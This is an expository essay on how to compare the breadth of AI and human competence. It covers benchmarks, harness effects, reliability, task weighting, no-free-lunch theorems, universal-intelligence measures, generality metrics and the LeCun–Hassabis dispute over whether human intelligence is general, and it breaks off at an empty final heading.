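# Comparing the breadth of AI and human competence

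## Tasks, competence and breadth

Researchers usually compare artificial intelligence with humans by giving both the same problems and scoring their answers. This works well enough for a single task, such as chess, at which a program beat the world's best player in 1997. Comparing the range of things each can do is harder. Current AI systems, most of them built on large language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text), outdo specialists in some subjects but fail at some problems that most people find easy. People's expertise is narrow in a different way. Most adults are neither good surgeons nor good translators, and a good surgeon is rarely a good translator.

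The breadth, or generality, of an agent (a person or a machine) is how much of a stated collection of tasks it can handle, not how well it does its best tasks.

### Tasks, scores and benchmarks

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gave one of the more careful definitions of a task. It consists mainly of something that produces situations and a rule that gives each response a numerical score. In chess, the situations are board positions. Skill at a task is the average result over many repetitions, and an agent counts as having solved the task if its skill is above a threshold. Chollet calls this threshold subjective, so a claim that AI has "solved" a task depends partly on where the threshold is set.

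A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a method for scoring them. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI evaluators, calls the set of items an "evaluation" and notes that others call it a benchmark.

The particular items in a benchmark matter to almost everyone only as examples of a kind of question. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on these questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar ones). On GPQA-Diamond, a set of questions in biology, chemistry and physics, some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the evidence did not show that the higher-scoring model was better at questions of that type.

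A benchmark is best thought of as a sample from a task distribution, which is a set of tasks and the weight each one carries in the overall result. The tasks are weighted even when nobody chooses the weights. If a test has 300 law questions and 100 medical ones, a plain average gives law three times the weight of medicine. Chollet makes the weights explicit by attaching a value to each task, and formal definitions of generality also depend on such choices.

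A capability profile lists an agent's scores by task or ability, before they are combined into an overall score. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) contains a well-known one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the breadth of a human mind.) It covers ten domains from a standard psychological theory of human abilities, and it shows the AI models of the time as strong in knowledge and very weak at storing new long-term memories. The overall scores, 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, don't show this weakness in memory.

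Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also propose ten headings, but different ones, and would score a system on each by the percentage of a human sample it outperforms. Two systems can also have similar relative strengths and weaknesses but differ in overall level. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports this pattern for several AI systems across eight dimensions. Factual memory and language were among the strongest dimensions for nearly every system, while planning of actions and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, were among the weakest. Researchers call such unevenness jaggedness.

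### The model and its harness

A model on its own takes in text or images and produces output, but it cannot open a file or run a program. For that it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as software that assembles the model's input at each step, runs the tools it calls, checks its output and controls when to retry or stop. The model and harness together make up the system, and the score measures the performance of the whole system.

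The choice of harness can make a large difference to a model's score. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, a harness from the model's own developer. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% under the standard harness, a range about half as large as the difference between Claude Opus 4.5's two scores.

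Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the harness often matters more than the model looks too strong as a general rule. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fits a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and finds that the choice of AI model shifts the score over a range 5.2 times as wide as the choice of harness does. Much of the disagreement is probably about scope, since Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and to models of similar strength. The same analysis also bears on breadth, because three quarters of the variation in scores was between benchmarks, which means that scores depended more on the benchmark than on the agent.

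The effect of a harness varies by model, so it cannot be subtracted from scores as a fixed bonus. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, ran four models under the same two harnesses, and the harness that helped one model did not consistently help another.

Burnell and colleagues think that the harness, the software around a model, should count as part of what is tested. Developers often do not disclose how their systems work inside, the model and harness may be hard to separate, and a result for the model alone would be of little use for judging the product people use. They admit that a model then seems to grow more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person grew more intelligent on being handed a calculator. They therefore propose giving people and AI systems the same instructions and the same access to tools. That seems right, and it means that a human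 score also needs a description of the tools the person had.

### Doing, learning, repeating and paying

"It can do the task" has at least four meanings: the agent can do the task now, can learn to do it, can do it dependably, or can do it at an acceptable cost. Headline writers tend to conflate these.

Chollet focuses on the difference between present skill and the ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that could have been used to learn many other things. A chess program's skill isn't evidence of such abilities, because its builders can program the skill in directly or provide more practice than any person could complete. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable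 ways to beat it within days. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. In outline, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and Chollet averages these contributions over a stated scope of tasks, with weights. Priors are the relevant knowledge an agent starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the test situations depart from what the agent could have prepared for. Of two agents that reach the same skill from the same starting point, the one that needed less practice gets the higher value.

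A fair comparison on these terms needs a shared set of tasks, a level of skill that both sides can reach, and similar starting knowledge. Similar starting knowledge is very hard to arrange with a language model, which is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chollet was also writing in 2019, and his low opinion of how well deep-learning systems generalize should not be applied to the systems of 2026. The distinction has held up better. Burnell and colleagues treat learning as a separate faculty in their scheme and list it among the areas where good benchmarks are scarce.

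Chollet grants that performance on a task is the right measure when the task as specified is the whole purpose. An employer with a pile of invoices, for example, does not care how the agent acquired its skill. But a comparison of breadth depends heavily on whether it measures present skill or what someone could have learned. An adult who speaks no Portuguese would score zero on a Portuguese test today but could pass it in a couple of years. Each person can do only a small part of what people do, but could have learned to do far more of it.

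Reliability is a separate matter because an average success rate hides it. Suppose one agent always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four, while a second agent has a 60% chance on every task. Both average 0.60. If each agent tries every task five times and one success is enough to pass, the first still passes 60% of the tasks and the second passes about 99%. If all five attempts must succeed, the first still passes 60% and the second passes about 8%. For this reason, NAAIMES warns evaluators that the way they combine repeated attempts affects what they are measuring.

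Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) quantify the difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For a task with success rate *p*, their consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when the outcome is always the same and 0 when success and failure are equally likely. The first agent above gets 1 and the second 0.04. They ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one simulating customer service. Consistency was low for all the models. Overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of model releases, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They acknowledge that two benchmarks with one harness each is a narrow base. People are inconsistent too, so a proper comparison would also have them repeat the tasks.

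In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) use a separate term, robustness, for success when conditions change, such as when a user rephrases a request. Rabanser and colleagues count this as part of reliability. A single run under fixed conditions does not measure it.

Cost also matters, and providers usually charge by the token, a short chunk of text that the model reads or writes. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a case in which changing the harness lowered one model's score from 57.8% to 52.1% and multiplied its input tokens by 65. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 configurations of models, harnesses and benchmarks, likewise finds that spending more does not reliably raise scores. According to NAAIMES, a higher reasoning effort setting within one system generally does help, but it costs more. Speed matters too. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system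 that books a flight in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, though both would get full marks for accuracy.

### A worked example

Take one person, one AI system and three kinds of task, with invented scores from 0 to 1.

| | Everyday visual problems | Text-based knowledge | Long projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| AI system | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

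With equal weights, the person's overall score is (0.90 + 0.50 + 0.60) ÷ 3, or 0.67. The AI's is 0.65, so the person leads.

Now suppose the comparison is for an office where most of the work is answering questions from documents, and the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The person's score becomes 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.60, and the AI's becomes 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.77. The AI leads comfortably, though neither agent's abilities have changed.

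Less lopsided weights can also reverse the ranking. If the other two kinds of task share the remaining weight equally, the ranking reverses once text-based knowledge carries more than about 36% of the total, slightly more than an equal third. Weights can change the ranking only because each side scores higher on at least one kind of task. If the AI had scored higher in all three columns, it would have led under any weights.

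The ranking of real systems can also depend on how fields are weighted. In *SciWorkBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol under the Codex harness scored 54.46 in biology, 61.18 in chemistry and materials, and 56.17 in physics. Claude Opus 5 under Claude Code scored 51.52, 67.59 and 51.73. GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 57.3 to 56.9 if the three fields count equally, but Claude Opus 5 leads by 59.6 to 58.2 if chemistry and materials gets half the weight and the other two fields get a quarter each.

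Every comparison of breadth requires choosing the tasks and their weights, the people, and the rule for combining scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, objects that the party making such a claim usually picks the tasks and leaves "human" undefined. In the example, the choice of person matters as much as the weights do. Someone who reads for a living might score 0.80 on text-based knowledge instead of 0.50 and would then beat the AI under both sets of weights, though only by 0.78 to 0.77 under the second. The rule also matters, because an average lets a strong result make up for a weak one. Under a rule that uses each side's lowest score instead, the original person and the AI tie at 0.50.

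## Why breadth depends on the choice of tasks

In the worked example above, changing the weights on three kinds of task reversed the ranking. If we try to avoid such choices by including every possible task and counting them all equally, the resulting measure can give every agent the same score.

### Counting every problem equally

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved this for search problems, where the aim is to find a good option by trying options one at a time. Their setting has a finite set of options and a finite set of values. A problem *f* assigns a value to each option, so three options and two values make 2³ = 8 possible problems. A search algorithm picks the next untried option on the basis of what it has tried and seen so far. Let *d* be the list of values it sees in its first *m* tries. The no-free-lunch theorem holds that for any two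 algorithms *a* and *b*, any *m* and any list *d*,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over all possible problems *f*. Put simply, each list of results turns up equally often across the problems, whichever algorithm does the searching. It follows that any measure of success calculated from the list has the same average for every algorithm.

For example, three boxes, A, B and C, each contain a prize or nothing, and two searchers may each open two of them. The first searcher always opens A and then B. The second opens C, then opens B if C held a prize and A if it didn't.

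| Boxes with prizes | Prizes found by first searcher | Prizes found by second searcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Both searchers find one prize on average, and at least one in six of the eight arrangements. The second searcher's more elaborate method doesn't help, because seeing what is in one box tells the searcher nothing about the others. For example, two of the four arrangements with a prize in C also have one in B.

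If breadth literally means the number of possible problems on which a searcher reaches some threshold, this result implies that all searchers are equally broad, and one that picks at random does just as well on average. The argument doesn't require the searcher to be a program, so it also applies to a person opening the boxes. It ignores computing time and counts only distinct tries. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes similar theorems for learning from examples, which concern predictions about cases outside the training data.

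However, real-world problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. Most possible problems have no pattern, while real ones usually do. For example, neighbouring places have similar weather, and a slightly longer route usually takes slightly more time. Wolpert and Macready themselves say that no class of problems met in practice has a uniform distribution. Wolpert adds that the uniform distribution is only a mathematical tool in the theorems, not a recommended assumption.

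Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms have the same average performance over a finite set of problems if and only if the problems are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the values among the options always produces another problem in the set. The three arrangements with exactly one prize form such a set, and each searcher finds two prizes across them. Igel and Toussaint report that sets that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

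But a person who knows only that the prizes follow some pattern has no reason to prefer either searcher. Suppose prizes always fill the boxes from the left, so that the possible arrangements are A, A and B, and all three. The first searcher then finds five prizes across the three arrangements and the second finds four. If prizes fill the boxes from the right, the first finds three and the second finds five. Wolpert and Macready prove a general version of this point by averaging over all possible distributions, and they again find that every algorithm performs equally well.

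An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it faces. Its expected score is the average of its scores on all the problems, weighted by the probability of each problem, which is a property of the world rather than of the algorithm.

This also matters for benchmarks. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each design search algorithms. Smith's have beaten Jones's on most problems so far. Without some assumption about how future problems relate to past ones, that record gives no reason to expect Smith to keep winning. Nearly everyone makes such an assumption, and it justifies contests with hidden test data, though Wolpert says that nobody has stated it formally. The assumption seems reasonable when the new tasks resemble the old ones, but it is much harder to defend when someone generalizes from exam questions to "all intellectual work".

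### Weighting environments by simplicity

If equal weights are useless, the next thing to try is a principled set of unequal ones. Legg and Hutter proposed the best-known set in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that answers an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a chess game or a game of guessing coin tosses. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so the weights cannot all be equal. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

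Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all these environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit in the program that describes an environment halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 3-bit program has weight 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024, so full reward in a single 3-bit environment counts for more than full reward in a hundred 10-bit ones. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10, and Legg and Hutter want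 a measure that likewise rewards agents for preferring the simpler explanation.

The measure's scores are sensible in some easy cases. Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores very low because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter are less sure about people. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

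Nobody can look up the answer, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and present their formula as a definition that practical tests could only approximate.

A more serious problem for a supposedly universal measure is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter fix a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and measure lengths on it. They regard the choice of machine as nearly harmless, because one such machine can run another's programs using a translator. If the translator takes 20 bits, switching machines adds at most 20 bits to the complexity of anything. This argument is good for complexity but much weaker for the weights, because a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

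Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can distort scores. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible universal intelligence when it and the measure use the same reference machine. An environment could give no reward forever if an agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. Some reference machines make this environment so easy to describe that it carries 99.9% of the total weight. If the measure uses one of these machines, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

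The same trick can rank any two agents with different first actions in either order. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any policy a computer can carry out, even one that never does anything, one can choose a reference machine that brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but "natural" has proved hard to define. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller to find a stable ranking of machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because no such ranking exists. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some ordinary machine, but Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that someone must then choose the ordinary machine.

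Two common programming languages might still rank real agents similarly, but this is not guaranteed. Universal intelligence therefore still depends on a choice of weights, which is harder to see because it is made by choosing the reference machine.

Leike and Hutter also show, without assigning weights to tasks, that no agent dominates any other across all the environments a computer program can describe. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. Dominance would be the ideal way to compare breadth, since no reweighting of the tasks could reverse the ranking. But wherever two agents would act differently, some environment gives full reward forever for the first agent's action and nothing for the second's, and another environment does the reverse. So a claim that one agent is at least as good as another at everything can only be true of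 a restricted set of tasks, and the claim should specify that set.

### Stating the distribution

Another response is to give up on a neutral distribution and require people to name the one they are using. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this into a definition. The generality of an agent *A* is its expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution μ, within a stated budget *B*:

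G(*A*; μ, *B*) = the average of Π(τ, *A*; *B*) over tasks τ drawn from μ.

Π is the agent's score on a task, from 0 to 1. Here μ is a distribution of tasks, whereas Legg and Hutter use it for a single environment. The budget can limit computing, memory, practice, time and the use of outside tools. The formula is the weighted average from the worked example with the resources included, and it works well as a way to record results. An agent that handles 90% of office tasks when given an hour for each may handle far fewer when given a minute, and the formula records the two results separately.

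Majumdar's definition of AGI requires more than a high average score. It has nine conditions, including transfer from earlier tasks to later ones and a realistic sense of one's own chances of success. To meet the condition for breadth, an agent must score at least θ on tasks that make up at least 1 − δ of the total weight. With θ = 0.7 and δ = 0.05, for example, it must score at least 0.7 on tasks that make up at least 95% of the weight.

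Majumdar then claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy these properties. If that were true in general, measurements of breadth would be almost useless, since nobody knows the real mix of tasks exactly.

The claim does not hold for the average. Moving a share *e* of the total weight to other tasks changes the average by at most *e*. The average falls by the full *e* only if the weight moves from tasks on which the agent scores 1 to tasks on which it scores 0. If 1% of the weight moves, an average of 0.90 cannot fall below 0.89. In the worked example, going from equal weights to office weights moved about 27% of the weight, and the AI's average rose by 0.12, less than the limit of about 0.27.

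A comparison between two agents is somewhat more sensitive, because moving weight between tasks can lower one agent's average while raising the other's. If a share *e* of the weight moves, the gap between their averages can change by up to 2*e*. Erasing a lead of 0.10 therefore requires moving at least 5% of the weight, while moving 0.5% could erase a lead of 0.01.

Pass marks behave differently, because a tiny change can move an agent from just above the line to just below it. Under the 95% rule, for example, this can happen when weight moves onto one task that the agent fails.

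| Share of tasks passed before the move | Share of weight that must move before the agent fails the rule |
|---|---|
| 95.0% | Anything above 0 |
| 95.5% | About 0.5% |
| 99.0% | About 4% |
| 100% | Just over 5% |

An arbitrarily small change in the weights can make an agent fail the breadth condition only if the agent has no margin. Majumdar's proof supports this. It moves a share η of the weight onto one failed task and concludes that the agent now fails the condition, but the argument requires η to be larger than δ, the failure rate that the condition allows. With δ = 0.05, more than 5% of the weight has to move, which is not an arbitrarily small amount. The stronger claim, that arbitrarily small changes are enough, follows only if the condition allows no failures or the agent has no margin. Majumdar's theorem on robustness, which concerns altered versions of tasks, has a similar gap,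 because its proof treats any failure as a breach even though the condition permits some.

So the fragility is mostly in verdicts such as "this is AGI", and reporting the average and the margin along with the verdict would remove most of it. But a large change in the tasks, such as going from written questions to household chores, may replace nearly all of the weight. The limit on the change in the average is then close to 1, so the average could change by almost any amount.

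Majumdar's other results on this point are sound. An agent that does well on one task and badly on another can pass under one distribution and fail under another, so calling an agent "general" is incomplete without specifying a distribution. He also shows that if an opponent chooses the weights for a finite list of tasks, the highest average an agent can guarantee is its lowest score on any of them, because the opponent will put all the weight there. In the worked example, both the person and the AI can guarantee only 0.50. This guarantee holds under all weightings, but it depends only on the agent's worst task, so adding one impossible task to the list reduces it to zero.

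### Chollet's efficiency over a scope

Chollet's formula from the previous section reduces the dependence on tasks differently, by rewarding efficient learning. Suppose two agents start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. If the first agent needs 0.3 units of experience and the second needs 0.7, the task adds 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.0 to the first agent's total and 0.5 to the second's.

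Chollet's measure of intelligence depends heavily on each task's generalization difficulty. To define it, Chollet compares the shortest program that performs perfectly in training with the shortest one that performs well enough in the test. The difficulty is the amount of extra program needed to get from the first to the second, as a fraction of the length of the second. If the first program also performs well enough in the test, the difficulty is 0 and the task contributes nothing, so a developer can't raise a system's measured intelligence by adding hundreds of such tasks. Extra training on tasks with nonzero difficulty can raise skill, but it also increases experience, which is in the measure's denominator.

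Chollet's formula removes one of the worst effects of choosing tasks, the advantage to whoever prepared for them. But someone still has to set the scope of tasks, and Chollet says that preferring one scope to another is subjective. An agent that learns languages quickly and motor skills slowly will score higher or lower depending on how many tasks of each kind the scope contains. Chollet also measures program length on a fixed reference machine, so the formula shares some problems with universal intelligence, including that nobody can calculate it exactly.

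Chollet limits the scope to human-relevant tasks because, he argues, people have no meaningful access to any others. He regards human intelligence as specialised too, which others dispute, and he rejects the search for a single absolute scale. He designed the ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, with this narrower scope in mind. The scope seems sensible for comparing AI with people, provided that nobody describes the result as a measure of intelligence in general.

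### Success up to a level of difficulty

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) tries to measure generality without a list of subject areas. It arranges tasks by difficulty and calls an agent fully general if it succeeds at everything up to some level, even a low one. A simple assistant that does all easy tasks and no hard ones is therefore fully general but not very capable, while a brilliant specialist may be very capable but not very general.

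In one example, two agents both average 0.625 over six tasks, each made up of four questions. The second agent is more general by the 2021 metric, though most people would choose the first, because it scores similarly on all six tasks while the second fails two completely. The two tasks that the second agent fails are the hard ones, and it is reliably good at easy questions of every kind. The first agent gets every question in one subject area wrong, including the easy ones, but its scores are still even because each task mixes several areas.

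The calculation uses ψ(*h*), the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty *h*. Three quantities follow from it:

- capability, Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*
- spread, *S* = √(2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²)
- generality, Γ = 1 ÷ *S*

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. Spread measures how far the curve departs from a step, which has full success up to some difficulty and none beyond it. For a step at difficulty *c*, capability is *c* and the integral in the formula for spread is *c*²/2, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Here are three invented agents, with difficulty running from 0 to 4.

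| Agent | Success at 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good at easy tasks | 100% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Equally good at all levels | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Good only at hard tasks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 2 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

All three have the same capability, and their ordinary averages would be the same if the four levels had equal weight. The third is the kind of agent people mean when they complain that an AI can solve olympiad problems but can't count. To compare tests with different scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also convert generality to a range from −1 to 1. A perfect step gets 1, success unrelated to difficulty gets 0, and success only on the hardest tasks gets −1.

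The researchers applied this to people, animals and AI systems. On mazes in which the solver collects dots, 496 people averaged 0.31 on the converted scale, and about 13% scored below zero, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. The researchers also compared 48 people with 12 programs on letter series, where the solver predicts or fills in letters. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet were highly capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series that fitted their method but missed simple ones that didn't.

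In a test of recognising distorted pictures, people had both the highest capability and the highest generality. People and macaques were reliable on the easiest pictures, with success rates always above 60%, but none of the six neural networks was. In another test, ten rats had to remember up to 72 smells, and their generality averaged only 0.28. Their success was only loosely related to the number of smells, which casts some doubt on whether the test measures a fixed memory capacity.

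On a set of simple learning problems, a group of basic learning programs was about as capable as a group of people and more general. In most of the tests, more capable agents were at least as general as less capable ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. The comparison with AI is based on small special-purpose programs and image classifiers from 2021 or earlier, so it should not be applied to current language models.

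The metric reduces the dependence on how someone divides tasks into subjects. If an agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty, the mix of subjects within each of those levels makes no difference. If two agents are both fully general in this sense, the more capable one solves every task that the other solves, so they can be compared by dominance. But real agents rarely solve everything up to a given level, so their results still depend on how subjects are weighted within each level. For example, if half the tasks at some level are word problems and half are picture problems, an agent that can do only the word problems has a success rate of 50% there, and a different mix would give a different rate.

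Researchers must also choose how to measure difficulty, and this choice can change which program ranks as the most general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues took 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species and measured each flower's difficulty in two ways. One way counts how many of the most similar flowers belong to a different species, and the other counts how many yes-or-no questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower. Under the first measure, a type of decision tree was the most general program and a neural network was the most capable. Under the second, with the same flowers and the same answers from the programs, a support vector machine was the most general and a linear discriminant was the most capable.

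The tasks that are easy for people may not be the ones that are easy for AI. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator, while recognising a friend in a crowd is effortless for a person but takes a computer a great deal of calculation. If difficulty means human effort, a program that multiplies perfectly but can't recognise anyone has low generality, because it manages the hard task and fails the easy one. If difficulty means the number of computing steps, the person has low generality for the same reason.

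## Whether human intelligence is general

Many definitions of AGI require a machine to match the range of human abilities, so they treat people as the model of general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are a bad model because human intelligence is specialised and only seems general to humans. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the paper's four authors, had argued the same thing publicly for years.

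### The argument that people are specialists

The argument that human intelligence is not general is that a general intelligence could do any task, or at least learn to, whereas people can do only a small part of all possible tasks well and could not learn most of the rest. Goldfeder and colleagues add that human intelligence feels general because people can't perceive their own blind spots.

They use this argument against two popular ideas. The first is that ordinary educated adults are general because they can plan, move about, handle objects and think abstractly. They reply that the same adults can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that human intelligence is general because it can specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. They find this closer to the truth, but reply that people adapt well only to the kinds of task that mattered in human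 evolution. In their view, both ideas are circular because they define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans are general.

Chess is their main example. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but computers play far better, and a program that beats him is no longer hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good only by human standards and humans are bad at chess. In a podcast quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said this is because brains lack the speed and memory to search through large numbers of possible moves. Another example is echolocation, the ability to locate objects by the echoes of one's own sounds. Some blind people learn to do it by clicking their tongues, but nowhere near as well as bats.

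They also appeal to Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while chess, which people find hard, is much easier for computers. The usual explanation is that our ability to walk evolved over a very long time, whereas we did not evolve to play chess. How hard a task feels therefore depends on how well evolution equipped us for it, and is weak evidence of how much computation it takes. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes Moravec's comparison of computers to a flood rising through a landscape of human competence, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion and social interaction on the peaks.

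The paradox is good evidence that people are much more efficient at some tasks than at others. It is weaker evidence for the premise that people can't learn most tasks, because people do learn arithmetic, chess and theorem proving, though slowly.

The chess example has a similar problem, because it depends on what counts as being able to play. No human can play chess if that means matching the best programs, but many people can if it means beating someone who has just learned the rules. The comparison with computers shows only that machines play chess better than people.

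Tasks that nobody can learn would support the premise better. Yampolskiy lists some that programs can do and people apparently can't, such as telling from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes, or recovering a password from the sound of typing. He also quotes Chollet's observation that people are good at finding short routes through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule based on going to the farthest point.

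LeCun's own example is a thought experiment, which Yampolskiy also quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose someone cut them in infancy and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same information, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene would no longer arrive side by side. LeCun says the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the connections in the visual part of the brain are mostly local. Nobody has done the experiment, but the reasoning is plausible. A learning program that ignored which inputs were neighbours would do equally well with either wiring, but it couldn't use the fact that neighbouring points usually look alike, as a normal brain does.

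### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X to LeCun's podcast in December 2025. As The Decoder reports, he called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis accepts that no finite system can do this and that any practical system must specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests.

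Hassabis holds that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, which could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation any computer can. Hassabis also used the chess example to support his view. Carlsen has finite memory and limited time for each move, he said, but people invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

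Goldfeder and colleagues reply that it is far from obvious that brains are approximate Turing machines, and that it would not matter much if they were. Real people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The ability to simulate a Turing machine is weak evidence that human intelligence is general. A person with a pencil and enough paper and time can follow any program by hand, but so can a cheap laptop with no software that anyone would call intelligent. Being able to carry out every procedure is different from being able to find the right one through experience. A human lifetime also severely limits how many steps a person can carry out. Yampolskiy suggests 120 years as a generous lifetime for judging what people could learn. At one step per second, that allows about 3.8 billion steps, which a single processor core completes in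 a second or two.

It is correct that people can solve only a sliver of all possible problems, but the same is true of every finite system. A rule that gives a yes or no for each combination of ten yes-or-no inputs has to cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with more than 300 digits. With 40 inputs, writing down a single arbitrary rule takes about 137 gigabytes, and with 100 inputs it would take more storage than exists on Earth. Any brain or data centre can therefore represent almost none of these rules, and almost all of them have no pattern that anyone would want to learn. The argument shows that people are not universal, which Hassabis had already granted, but it gives no reason to think they are narrower than anything else.

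Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "general". LeCun's side reserves it for the ability to do or learn anything, while Hassabis uses it for what a system could learn if it had no practical limits. They agree on much of the substance. Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Goldfeder and colleagues also reject several definitions of AGI because nothing with finite resources could satisfy them. If no finite system can be general in their sense, then people aren't general either, but this doesn't distinguish people from any other finite system.

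Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is only semantics. They answer that words matter when they define a field's goal, and that the belief in human generality has led people to set AI the needlessly limited goal of imitating humans. Their answer may be a good reason to choose a different word, but it isn't evidence about what people can do.

Other questions are factual, such as which tasks people can learn, how well and how fast. Experiments could settle many of them. For example, nobody can conclude that people are unable to learn to identify smoking habits from a retina until some have trained hard at it and failed.

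### One adult, one lifetime, one species

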